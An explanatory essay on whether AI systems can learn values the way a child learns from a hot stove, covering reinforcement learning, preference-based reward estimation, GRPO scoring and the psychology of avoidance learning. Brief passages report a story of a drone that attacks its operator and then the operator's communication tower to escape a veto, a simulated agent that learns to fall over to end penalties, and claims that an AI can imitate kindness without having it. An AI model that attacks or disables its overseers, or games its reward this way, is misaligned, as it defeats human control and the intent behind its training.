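# Can machines learn values the way children learn to avoid a hot stove?

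## The comparison and what it assumes

The hot stove comparison likens training an artificial intelligence (AI) system to the way a child learns from a burn. A child who touches a hot stove feels pain and keeps away from stoves afterwards. Engineers train many AI systems with scores for good and bad behaviour. If the comparison holds, well-chosen scores could give a machine values in much the same way, such as an aversion to lying or to hurting people. The comparison belongs to the debate about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good for people.

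### The parts of the stove lesson

A child's lesson from a hot stove has at least six parts. The first three are a hazard (the hot surface), a sensor (the nerve endings in the child's skin) and a built-in dislike of pain. The fourth is a learning rule that connects the pain with what came just before it, the sight of the stove and the reaching hand, and makes reaching less likely next time. Fifth, the child generalises, applying the lesson to new situations, such as a different burner. Finally, the child survives, the burn heals, and the child can use the lesson for life.

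Detecting heat is different from disliking it. A thermometer detects heat without disliking it, but people easily confuse the two because pain seems to do both. The dislike is also separate from the learning rule. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay on the motives of future AI systems, makes this same distinction in humans, where a fixed rule makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, while a learning algorithm gradually shapes a person's motives to fit that rule.

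### Learning from reward

The machine counterpart of the stove lesson is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score, and changes so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose a kitchen robot receives +1 for each plate it delivers and −10 for each touch of a hotplate. These numbers are called rewards, or penalties when they are negative, and the rule that sets them is the reward function. The robot's policy is the part that turns a situation into an action, or into probabilities of actions. Early in training the policy is close to random, and nobody shows the robot the right movement, so it has to find one by trying. When it swings its arm low over the cooker and touches the hotplate, it receives −10, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the low swing becomes less likely.

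Many systems also have a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or plan. When the arm hangs just above the hotplate, the reward is zero because nothing has happened yet. But if one such moment in five ends in a touch and the other four end in a delivered plate, the value is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 1 = −1.2, and a robot that uses its value function to choose actions will back off before it touches the hotplate. When the outcome differs from the estimate, the algorithm uses the difference, called the prediction error, to correct the estimate.

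"Value" in this technical sense means a forecast of reward, which differs from the values in the question of whether a machine can learn values. A system that forecasts reward very well may have no values that a parent would recognise.

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, says the reward function is arbitrary. For a chess program it is winning the game, for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts, and for animals in general it is avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure. Sutton would add some reward for understanding one's surroundings better. He also stresses that reward is a small but crucial part of what a learner takes in. An animal builds a model of what leads to what by acting and watching the results, and most of that model has nothing to do with reward. For example, a child who learns from a burn that stoves hurt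 has already learned what a stove looks like and how to reach it.

With these terms in hand, the six parts have rough counterparts in a machine.

| Part | In the child | In a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A hot surface | Any outcome the designers want to prevent, from a collision to a false answer |
| Sensor | Nerve endings in the skin | Whatever detects the outcome: a temperature probe, a human rater, a checking program |
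| Built-in dislike | Pain is bad from birth | A reward function that assigns a penalty |
| Learning rule | Changes in the brain that make reaching less likely | An algorithm that adjusts the policy |
| Generalisation | Caution around other stoves | Behaviour in situations outside the training |
| Survival | The finger heals | A simulator, a restart or a saved copy, where one exists |

Some of these matches are looser than they look. Evolution settled what hurts a child before the parents had any say, whereas an engineer can quickly add a new penalty for a machine. It is also uncertain whether machines will generalise well. Sutton told Patel that training on one situation always affects behaviour in others, for better or worse, and that nothing in the standard algorithm makes the effect a good one. Patel objected that language models had gone from failing at basic sums to solving Mathematical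 Olympiad problems, which looked like good generalisation. Sutton replied that some problems have only one way to a right answer, and that finding it would not count as generalising well. What is learned can survive more easily in machines than in families. Sutton points out that every new child must learn from the start, but engineers could let one digital system learn and then copy the result into the next.

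### How developers build a language model

Much of the recent talk about raising AI concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build these models in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) describe the model that results from training on an enormous quantity of text as an extremely powerful autocomplete.

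The later stage turns the autocomplete into an assistant. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, list the usual methods: fine-tuning, which here means further training on examples of good answers, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, and feedback from other AI systems. With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the developers estimate a reward function from the choices. According to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the common approach assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

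σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If the two answers deserve equal reward, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A deserves two points more, the chance is about 88%. The developers search for the reward function that best fits the recorded choices, then train the model to score well on it. Where a program can check the result, as with a maths problem that has a known answer, they can leave out the raters and reward correct answers directly.

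Pretraining has no obvious counterpart in the stove lesson, because the model isn't burned and only processes what other people have written about burns. Sutton does not accept that a model at this stage has a goal at all, because predicting a token changes nothing in the world. Patel thinks it does have a goal, which is to predict the next token, and that a pretrained model is a sensible base for later learning from experience. Aydin and colleagues hold that a model picks up most of its patterns of reasoning during pretraining, along with whatever values the text happens to contain. So a language model has processed a great deal of writing about pain, blame and kindness before it receives its first penalty, whereas a toddler encounters the stove before learning to read.

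### Ends and means

Something has terminal value for a person who wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value for a person who wants it because it leads to something else they want. An observer often can't tell which kind of value is involved from behaviour alone. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns her tastes from her choices. She chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. But if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should find a healthier ice cream.

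The distinction matches the one between reward and the value function. Reward represents what Alice wants for its own sake, while the value function also includes what she expects to lead to it. Her choices depend on both, so a method that treats every choice as evidence of reward will misclassify means as ends.

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state model to show that a small mistake of this kind can do a lot of damage. An agent starts in a common state with zero reward. It can pass through an intermediate state, with a reward of -1, to a goal state with a large reward, say 1,000. It then returns to the common state for a long wait, say 100 steps. Each loop yields 999 over 102 steps, or a little under 10 per step. Suppose the estimated reward function wrongly gives the intermediate state a reward of 50, because people are glad to be there on the way to something better. An agent that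 maximizes this estimate will stay in the intermediate state, since 50 per step is more than the loop yields. Its true reward is then -1 at every step, the worst result the model allows.

The stove example has the same ambiguity. A child who avoids the stove may have come to dislike stoves, or may dislike only pain and keep away to prevent it.

### Who draws the comparison

The idea of raising a machine like a child is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might write an adult mind by hand. As a quicker method, he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", so it might be easy to program. As a first approximation,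 he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. This process would resemble evolution, except that the experimenter would be better able to identify what went wrong.

Part of that education closely resembles reinforcement learning. Turing wanted a machine in which a punishment signal makes the events shortly before it unlikely to recur, while a reward signal makes the events that led to it more likely to recur. He noted that defining punishment and reward this way doesn't assume the machine has feelings. He had built one such child machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

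Turing thought punishment and reward could "at best" be part of the teaching. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil can receive no more information than the rewards and punishments carry. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, above all a language for giving orders. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey the language, and would then need far fewer of them. Turing also considered building in a system of logic. If such a machine takes everything the teacher says as true, and the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine can derive the order for itself, and it is built to then start the homework. Turing expected the teacher to remain largely ignorant of what was going on inside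 the pupil, much as developers of language models are now.

Drechsler and Plump trace "model raising", which Aydin and colleagues proposed in a June 2025 paper, back to the child machine. Model raising would put values into the training text from the first token onward. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that relying on human analogies is risky, but they argue that humans are the only generally intelligent organisms anyone has ever aligned, so there is nothing else to learn from.

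Chirag Shah, a professor of information and computer science at the University of Washington, drew the comparison from raising his own children. When they were in kindergarten, he could control nearly every part of their lives but knew this would not last, he told the University of Washington Information School for *In 'Raising AI,' professor draws parallels from parenthood* (2026). Describing his book in *Raising AI*, Shah (2026) argues that restrictions work on AI about as long as they work on a toddler. He repeats a story about a military drone whose human operator could veto its strikes. In the story, the drone attacked the operator, and after the designers added a penalty for that, it attacked the operator's communication tower instead. Shah acknowledges that this may have been only a thought experiment, so it illustrates the worry but isn't evidence for it.

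Instead of more rules, Shah proposes giving AI autonomy in three stages. In the first, conformity, the system follows strict rules while it can do little. In the second, consultation, explanation and negotiation are introduced as its abilities broaden. In the third, collaboration, the system becomes a partner once it has surpassed people in some fields. The book includes a nine-year plan. Shah insists he is not claiming that AI is a child, is conscious, or has rights. His claim is about the structure of the relationship, and he says he is borrowing the method of parenting, not the sentiment.

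In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, written when GPT-3 was still an impressive language model, the psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out that people have always faced an alignment problem with their children. Parents, grandparents and teachers raise intelligent, autonomous people who mostly share their goals but can change or reject them. Gopnik doubts that a machine could simply work out what humans want and serve it, because humans are bad at knowing what they want. In her account, a father caring for a helpless infant extends his own interests to include the infant's and expects nothing in return. If truly autonomous artificial agents ever appear, Gopnik concludes, people will have to care for them and help them form goals of their own. She does not think such agents have appeared. In remarks quoted by the John Templeton Foundation, she rejects the story of a super-intelligent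 agent taking over the world as a description of what current systems are doing.

Others have taken a similar approach. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, summarises an article in which the writer Brian Christian traces alignment research from simple reward mechanisms towards relationships that resemble care. Patel suggested a more modest version to Sutton: parents cannot plan what their children will do with power, but they can try to raise them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, and that may be a reasonable target for AI. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, and said that children come up with values that seem strange to their parents anyway.

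Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, write in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* that neither babies nor AIs are blank slates. They say that the lessons that work on children do so because of what a human brain already contains. They add that an AI that learns to imitate kindness need not be kind, just as an AI that imitates a drunk does not become drunk.

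### Two claims in one comparison

Some of this disagreement arises because the comparison combines two claims. The first is that machines can learn to avoid harmful outcomes, and the second is that they can come to care about what we care about. The stove lesson by itself is an example of avoidance, because the child starts out disliking its own pain and none of the six parts involves anyone else's. *How evolution succeeds and fails at value alignment* finds a similar gap within human motives. The biological link from pain to a reward signal can be quite simple, but it is much harder to see how a brain could encode "care for your children" so that it still works in environments unlike the one it evolved in.

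Turing's system of punishments requires the machine only to learn avoidance and obey orders. Gopnik wants the pupil to care and to be free to disagree. Shah is harder to place because he sets aside the machine's inner life but criticizes advocates of openness, arguing that public scrutiny catches errors without instilling values.

A robot can learn avoidance without learning values. For example, a kitchen robot that has kept its arm off the hotplate since its first few penalties may still do nothing when a toddler reaches for it, if no one has ever scored the robot on how it responds to that.

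## How a burn teaches a child to avoid the stove

A child pulls their hand away from a hot stove by reflex, without having to learn to. Nerve endings in the skin respond to damaging heat, and one of their sensors, a protein called TRPV1, becomes active above about 42 °C, according to *Tooth Pulp Afferents and Transient Receptor Potential (TRP) Ion Channels*. The nerves signal the spinal cord, which triggers the withdrawal. Even anaesthetised animals withdraw from heat, according to *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior*, so this reflex needs neither experience nor felt pain.

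The pain comes in two waves because two kinds of nerve fibre carry it at different speeds. In *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds*, Plaghki, Decruynaere and colleagues (2010) set out to time both by warming volunteers' skin with a laser, which stopped when the volunteer felt pain. *Therapeutic use of botulinum toxin in pain treatment* attributes a sharp, brief pain to one kind of fibre and a dull, lasting pain to the other. The hand has usually moved by the time the dull pain sets in, so it does little to limit the burn. It can still make the child protect the finger while it heals, and it can teach the child to avoid the stove.

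*Organization of Neural Systems for Aversive Information Processing* (Kobayashi, 2012) describes several layers of defence against harm. The oldest is fast, stereotyped escape, and the most flexible is deliberate thought. The stove comparison relies on learning by association, which lies between them.

### The link between the stove and the pain

After the burn, the sight of the stove makes the child expect pain. Psychologists call this kind of learning Pavlovian conditioning, after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs came to salivate at the sound of a metronome that had accompanied their food. *Pain, decisions, and actions* describes a laboratory version in which a person sees a harmless shape, then feels painful heat, and comes to fear the shape.

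Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed the best-known mathematical rule for this learning in 1972:

V ← V + α(λ − V)

Here V is how strongly the child expects pain on seeing the stove, λ is the pain that follows (1 for a burn, 0 for none), and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The prediction error, λ − V, is the same kind of quantity that corrects a robot's value function.

If α is 0.5, the first burn raises V from 0 to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. The second raises it to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, and the third to 0.875. Each burn adds half as much as the one before because the child is less surprised.

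| Learning rate α | V after 1 burn | V after 2 burns | V after 3 burns | Burns needed for V to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.271 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |

A child who learns the lesson from one burn therefore needs an α near 1.

*Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015), a review of the field, describes surprise as the basic premise of the model. This premise explains an effect called blocking. Suppose a child has already learned to expect pain from a glowing ring, with V at 0.875, and then burns a finger on a ring that both glows and hums. When several cues appear together, the model adds up their V values before it computes the error. The error here is 0.125, so at α = 0.5 the hum gains 0.0625. The child learns almost nothing about the hum, even though it came before the pain just as the glow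 did.

Brain scans have found activity that follows this kind of error in several regions. The formula needs a signed error, one that distinguishes "worse than expected" from "better than expected". *Functional dissociation of stimulus intensity encoding and predictive coding of pain* cites evidence of signed errors in the striatum and part of the brainstem, but of only the size of the surprise in the amygdala. It also notes that how the brain represents these errors is not fully understood. In *The human insula processes both modality-independent and pain-selective learning signals*, Horing and Büchel (2022) taught 47 people to associate cues with painful heat or loud noise, to test whether the insula, a fold of the cortex involved in pain, reacts to surprising pain in particular or to anything unpleasant. They found signals of both kinds. In *Different brain systems support learning from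 received and avoided pain*, some regions responded more strongly to unexpected pain, and others to the absence of expected pain. These results are consistent with the brain computing something like λ − V, but they are correlations and can't show that the signals cause learning.

### Why the habit lasts

The simple rule wrongly predicts that a child who has started to keep away from the stove will soon reach for it again. The child still sees the stove every day and nothing hurts, so λ is now 0. At α = 0.5, V falls from 0.875 to about 0.44 on the first day and 0.22 on the second, and is below 0.01 by the end of a week. This weakening of a learned response when the cue keeps appearing without the pain is called extinction. Many conditioned fears weaken this way, but avoidance often continues after the fear has faded.

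Krypotos and colleagues explain that the behaviourists who dominated psychology in Orval Mowrer's time would not accept an event that had not occurred as the cause of an action. They therefore could not say that a child stays away from the stove because doing so prevents a burn. Mowrer's two-factor theory offered another explanation. The first factor is Pavlovian learning, in which the burn makes the sight of the stove frightening. The second is learning from consequences. When the frightened child steps back, the fear drops, and Mowrer held that this relief strengthens the habit of stepping back, while preventing a burn is only a by-product.

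The theory requires fear to drive avoidance, but experiments soon produced avoidance that fear did not seem to explain. Richard Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump a barrier at the sound of a buzzer they had paired with shocks. The dogs kept jumping long after the shocks had stopped for good, even though hearing the buzzer repeatedly without shock normally reduces fear. In Murray Sidman's experiments, rats learned to avoid shocks that came at fixed intervals without any warning signal, so there was nothing obvious for them to fear or escape. Mowrer's defenders could reply that the passage of time served as the signal. The theory also implies that leaving a frightening situation while still very afraid rewards a phobic patient for leaving. In the clinical studies that Krypotos and colleagues review, patients improved about equally whether their fear was high or low when the session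 ended.

Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed that the animal learns two expectations, one for acting and one for not acting. For the child these would be "pain if I touch" and "no pain if I stay away". Staying away confirms the second without testing the first, so the expectation of pain from touching can remain at 0.875 however often the child walks past. This account also explains why the treatment called response prevention works. When therapists present the feared thing and block every escape, the patient learns that the expected harm doesn't come, and later avoids the thing less.

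Peter Lovibond extended the theory by proposing that fear depends on expected harm. This explains why an animal that has stopped showing fear can show it again if an experimenter blocks its escape route. Krypotos and colleagues judge that Lovibond's model accounts for most of the findings. However, the model assumes that all such learning rests on explicit, reasoned knowledge of what leads to what, which is a strong assumption to make about rats.

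Avoidance can fade eventually. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* models data from rodents that kept avoiding for many trials after the shocks had stopped, but after 270 trials were staying past the moment when the shock used to come. But the rodents had to jump a barrier, which takes more effort than walking around a stove. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* reports experiments in which two pairings of a cue with shock left people with some fear even after they had seen the cue twelve times without shock. When they had the chance to avoid with little effort, they did so again. The participants had been warned which cue would bring the shock, which may have slowed the extinction. Still, the result suggests that very little fear is enough to maintain a habit that takes almost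 no effort. Mistaken fears can last for the same reason, a bias known as the hot stove effect.

### What the learner is ready to connect

When a child touches a hot stove, a radio may be playing, the room may smell of soup, and the child may taste a biscuit. All of these come just before the pain, so a general learning rule would link the pain to them as readily as to the stove. Until the 1960s, many psychologists thought that the principles of learning were the same for any cue and any outcome.

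John Garcia came across evidence against this view while studying low doses of radiation. His rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came in plastic bottles, but not in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. He suspected that the plastic had changed the water's taste. *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) describes the experiment that followed. Rats drank water slightly sweetened with saccharin from a spout that set off a light and a noise at each lick. Some were then made ill by radiation or a lithium injection, while others received a shock to the feet. Later the experimenters tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

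Domjan (2015) explains in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that the reversal makes the design strong. If tastes were easier to learn about, both groups should have avoided the taste. If illness were a stronger punishment, the ill rats should have avoided everything more. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. His group then repeated the experiment with the size and taste of food pellets as the two cues and got the same pattern.

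The original experiment had no control groups, and critics offered another explanation. Shock might make a rat wary of any light or noise for a while, and illness might make it wary of any taste, without the rat connecting one particular event with another. Miller and Domjan found both effects, but the wariness after a shock was gone within five minutes and the wariness after illness within six hours.

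They then answered the critics with an experiment in which this could not matter. Each rat was exposed once to either a light or a taste, followed by illness, shock or a harmless injection. The next day, the researchers shocked the rats that had been ill and made the shocked rats ill, so both groups had experienced illness and shock. Four days later, the rats almost completely avoided the light if it had come before shock and the taste if it had come before illness. Domjan reports no sign of learning when the light had come before illness or the taste before shock.

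Rats can also connect a taste with illness that begins hours later, a delay that prevents other kinds of conditioning. This makes sense for an animal that has to learn about food. Weber and Yee (2025), in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, argue that the signal that sustains learning about food arises inside the body during digestion, not from the taste itself. People seem to learn about food in a similar way. *Classical Conditioning* describes how Seligman fell ill after eating a steak with béarnaise sauce. Although the cause turned out to be flu, he developed an aversion to the sauce, but not to the steak, the restaurant or his fellow guests.

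The actions an animal uses to protect itself are also partly prepared. Robert Bolles pointed out that an animal in the wild may not survive its first mistake, so it can't rely on trial and error to discover its defences. Rats quickly learn to avoid shock by running, but they are much slower to learn to avoid it by rearing up. If children resemble rats here, the stove is an easy lesson, because it connects something seen with pain in the skin and the required response is to keep away. The learning rate α then depends on the cue and outcome, and evolution has set some of the rates high. The rats' uneven learning doesn't fit Alan Turing's picture of a child's brain as a notebook with lots of blank sheets.

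### Children who feel no pain

A few children are born unable to feel the pain that teaches others to avoid a hot stove. GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, a reference article for clinicians, puts the condition's frequency at about one in a million, based on fewer than 30 known cases in the United Kingdom. Infants with the condition may bite off their fingertips or the tip of the tongue, and some burn themselves. Older patients break bones without feeling it, and almost all develop badly damaged joints.

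*Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 178 published cases of a form of the condition that also prevents sweating. Of these patients, 75% had injured themselves by behaviour such as biting, 63% had fractures or deformed joints, and 24% had recurrent or severe infections. The true rates may be higher, because the reviewers counted a symptom as absent if a report didn't mention it. But 75% of the patients also had an intellectual disability, which could itself make it harder to learn about hazards.

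Other genetic forms usually leave intelligence normal, so they give a cleaner comparison. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a Turkish boy whose early development was normal. When he was 15 months old, hot liquid burned his face, neck and body but apparently caused him no pain, which is how his condition was discovered. He later bit himself, knocked his head and had several painless skull fractures.

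*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething, ulcerated her tongue and broke a bone in her foot at the age of four. By the time she was five, adults had taught and reasoned with her until she stopped biting her fingers. She seemed able to sense temperature, so she had at least part of the sensor needed for the stove lesson but, like a thermometer, lacked the built-in dislike. Explanation had made up for some of what was missing.

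These injuries show that pain protects children, but not how much of the protection comes from learning, because pain also stops an injury from getting worse. One of Cho and colleagues' own patients, a girl of normal intelligence, wrenched her ankle at seven and felt nothing. She went to hospital a week later because her foot was still swollen, and doctors found a fracture. It had gone undiagnosed because she felt no pain, not because she had failed to learn from an earlier injury.

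Other people can do part of what pain does. GeneReviews advises families to guard every heater, teach the child about the condition and check for unnoticed injuries every day. In *Improved Outcomes in Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis (CIPA)*, Shmueli, Ling and colleagues (2025) followed 59 patients at a hospital in southern Israel that opened a special clinic for them in 2018. After it opened, the rate of hospital stays fell by 31%, but the rate of surgery barely changed, from 2.8 to 2.7 operations per 1,000 days, and surgeons carried out at least 20 amputations over the next seven years. The study had no control group, so other changes may have contributed to the fall in hospital stays. Even so, frequent examinations clearly did not fully replace pain.

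Knowing about the danger is not always enough either. GeneReviews links the scarcity of male patients over 20 to risky behaviour, such as extreme sports and picking fights, that the lack of pain encourages.

### Learning hazards without injury

Most children can learn about stoves without burning themselves. Krypotos and colleagues describe two other ways to learn avoidance, by watching someone else and by being warned. Some species also avoid certain threats without learning to. Mice and deer avoid substances from predators' urine even if they have never met the predator, though nobody had shown a similar effect in humans when their review appeared.

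Rhesus monkeys raised in the laboratory are usually not afraid of snakes. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* recounts an early experiment by Susan Mineka and colleagues in which such monkeys watched their parents react to real and toy snakes. Five of the six observers readily became afraid of snakes, and they showed the fear in new settings too.

Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, then asked whether a monkey could learn to fear anything this way. They filmed monkeys reacting with terror to a snake, then edited the film so that the monkeys seemed terrified of a toy snake in one version and of silk flowers in the other. Twenty-two laboratory-raised monkeys each watched one version over 12 sessions. Afterwards, each had to reach over a toy snake or silk flowers to get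 food. The monkeys from the snake group hesitated and showed signs of fear, such as retreating to the back of the cage. The flower group reached for the food as quickly as before. A second experiment with 20 monkeys had the same outcome, with a toy crocodile in place of the snake and a toy rabbit in place of the flowers.

In related work, monkeys learned to use flowers as a signal for food about as fast as they learned to use toy snakes, so the flowers were not simply harder to learn about. The difference appeared only when the monkeys were learning fear. This supports the theory of preparedness, which holds that evolution has made primates quick to fear things that threatened their ancestors. The theory would also explain why phobias of snakes are common and phobias of electrical outlets are not. Stoves are modern too, so a parent's frightened face may teach a child less about a stove than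 about a snake.

A calm example can make fear harder to learn. Mineka and Cook found that monkeys who had first watched another monkey behave calmly around snakes later learned little or no fear from a frightened one, according to *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations*. A parent who handles hot pans casually for months may make a later warning less effective.

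Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps compared all three routes in an experiment that *Social modulation of decision-making* summarises. Some participants learned that a picture was dangerous by being shocked themselves, some by watching another person, and some by being told by the experimenters. The researchers then showed the pictures either openly or so briefly, with another image immediately afterwards, that participants were not aware of seeing them. All three groups reacted with fear to the pictures they could see, but only those who had learned from shocks or by watching also reacted to the hidden ones. A warning can therefore produce fear, but that fear seems to depend more on noticing the danger than fear learned in the other two ways does.

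Watching someone get hurt doesn't teach an observer what to avoid unless the observer has some idea of the cause. In *Observational learning of fear in real time procedure*, 35 young men each watched a friend receive shocks after one of two signals. All the observers reacted strongly to the friend's distress, but only those who had worked out which signal came before the shocks later reacted more to that signal than to the safe one. Similarly, a toddler who sees a brother scream in the kitchen may be upset without knowing that the stove burned him.

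Words can help by naming the cause of the burn, and they can extend the lesson to other objects. Augustson and Dougher first taught people to sort eight arbitrary symbols into two groups, then paired one symbol from the first group with shock. When participants could press a button to avoid the shock, they also pressed it for other symbols from that group, which had never been paired with shock. A child who has learned that the stove and the iron are both "hot" could likewise avoid the iron after a burn from the stove.

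## What a reward does inside a machine

In a machine, a penalty is a number in a calculation. Developers usually apply rewards to language models through policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. A stove problem with one decision is small enough to work through by hand.

### One penalty, step by step

Suppose a policy has two actions, touching the stove and staying away, and a score for each. The probability of touching is σ(touch score − stay-away score), where σ is the same function that turned differences in reward into raters' choices. Both scores start at 0, so the machine touches the stove half the time. The reward is −1 for touching and 0 for staying away.

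On its first attempt the machine happens to touch the stove. The algorithm changes the score of the chosen action by

learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of the chosen action)

At a learning rate of 0.2, the score for touching changes by 0.2 × (−1) × (1 − 0.5) = −0.1. With only two actions, the other score moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The scores are now −0.1 and +0.1, and the probability of touching is σ(−0.2), or about 0.45.

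If the machine had stayed away, the reward of 0 would have made the product 0 and left the scores unchanged. Half of all first attempts therefore lower the touch score by 0.1 and half leave it alone, for an average change of −0.05. One average update brings the probability of touching to σ(−0.1), about 0.475. A child with a high learning rate needs only one burn, but the machine would need about 33 such updates to get below 10% and about 270 to get below 1%, because the less often it touches the stove, the less often it receives the penalty.

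The machine's habit also lasts without fear to sustain it. If someone disconnects the stove, both actions earn 0, so every update is 0 and the policy stays the same. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, by contrast, the expectation of pain would fade with each harmless encounter.

### Penalties and missed rewards

Adding 1 to both rewards means that touching earns 0 and staying away earns +1. If the machine touches the stove, nothing changes. If it stays away, the touch score falls by 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1. The average change is still −0.05, although the machine never receives a penalty. Adding other constants to both rewards gives the same average.

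| Reward for touching | Reward for staying away | Touch score changes after touching by | Touch score changes after staying away by | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0 | +1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| +99 | +100 | +9.9 | −10 | −0.05 |

The constant cancels because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1. Extra reward makes whichever action the machine took more likely and the others less likely, and these effects sum to zero over all the actions. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) credits the result to a 1992 paper by Williams and notes that the constant still affects how much individual updates vary. In the last row of the table, a machine that touches the stove first will almost certainly touch it again next time, and only the average over many attempts is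 correct. In the third row, every attempt has the same effect. Developers usually subtract something close to the average reward before each update to reduce this variation.

A penalty and a missed reward can have the same effect on learning. For example, a burn and a missed biscuit produce the same average update if each scores one point less than the alternative.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when the machine can end an episode (one attempt from start to finish) early, because the constant changes the total more in a longer episode. Suppose a kitchen robot earns −0.2 at each step of a ten-step shift, for a total of −2. If it topples over at the first step and ends the episode, it loses only 0.2, so toppling is the better policy. Adding 1 to each step's reward makes finishing the shift the better policy, since the full shift then earns 8 and toppling earns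 0.8.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) trained a simulated pendulum to balance upright and ended the episode if it swung too far. When every step carried a penalty, training could settle on falling over at once, because that ended the penalties. An "alive bonus" for each step before the end mitigates the problem. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) used the same effect in a landing task, where the end of an episode generally meant success. It kept all the rewards negative to encourage the agent to finish.

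*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) analyses a smaller exception that arises in large-scale training. Developers often use one program to generate a model's attempts and another to update the model, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same action. To correct for this, developers weight each attempt by the ratio of the two probabilities, and many cap the ratio to keep a few attempts from dominating. Suppose the probability of touching the stove is 0.4 in the generating program and 0.5 in the training program. The weights are 1.25 for touching and 0.83 for staying away. A cap of 1.2 reduces the weight for touching, so the average change is −0.048 when touching earns a penalty and −0.05 when staying away earns a reward.

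### How developers score a language model

Many developers now take the constant from the model's other attempts at the same task. In a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model tries each task several times, and each attempt receives the signal

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*OR Else* (2026) explains that attempts scoring above their group's mean get a positive signal and those scoring below it get a negative one. The mean replaces a learned value function, so developers don't have to train one.

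Suppose a model tries a maths problem 16 times, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 attempts succeed, each right answer gets a signal of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If 15 succeed, the single wrong answer gets about −3.87. A wrong answer earns 0 in both cases, but its effect on the model is almost seven times as large in the second. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every signal is 0 and the model learns nothing. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for maths and search, describes training that discards such groups for this reason and draws new ones.

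The method uses many attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. During training, its first-try accuracy on a school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The more recent ZGCM-1 used either 384 or up to 3,072 attempts per step, each up to 65,536 tokens long.

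A model learns very little from each attempt. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) calculates that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. Turing made the same point about teaching a poem by blows. The paper suggests that this can also be an advantage. Training on worked examples teaches a model many details irrelevant to the task, whereas a reward carries only what matters for the score, so a model can learn from it by changing very little.

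### How a reward differs from pain

The reward usually isn't part of the model's input. In the standard set-up that Han and Hu describe, the input at each step is the prompt and the tokens the model has produced so far. The reward comes after the last token and goes to the training program, which uses it to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The next attempt starts from slightly different weights, but its input contains no record that an earlier attempt failed.

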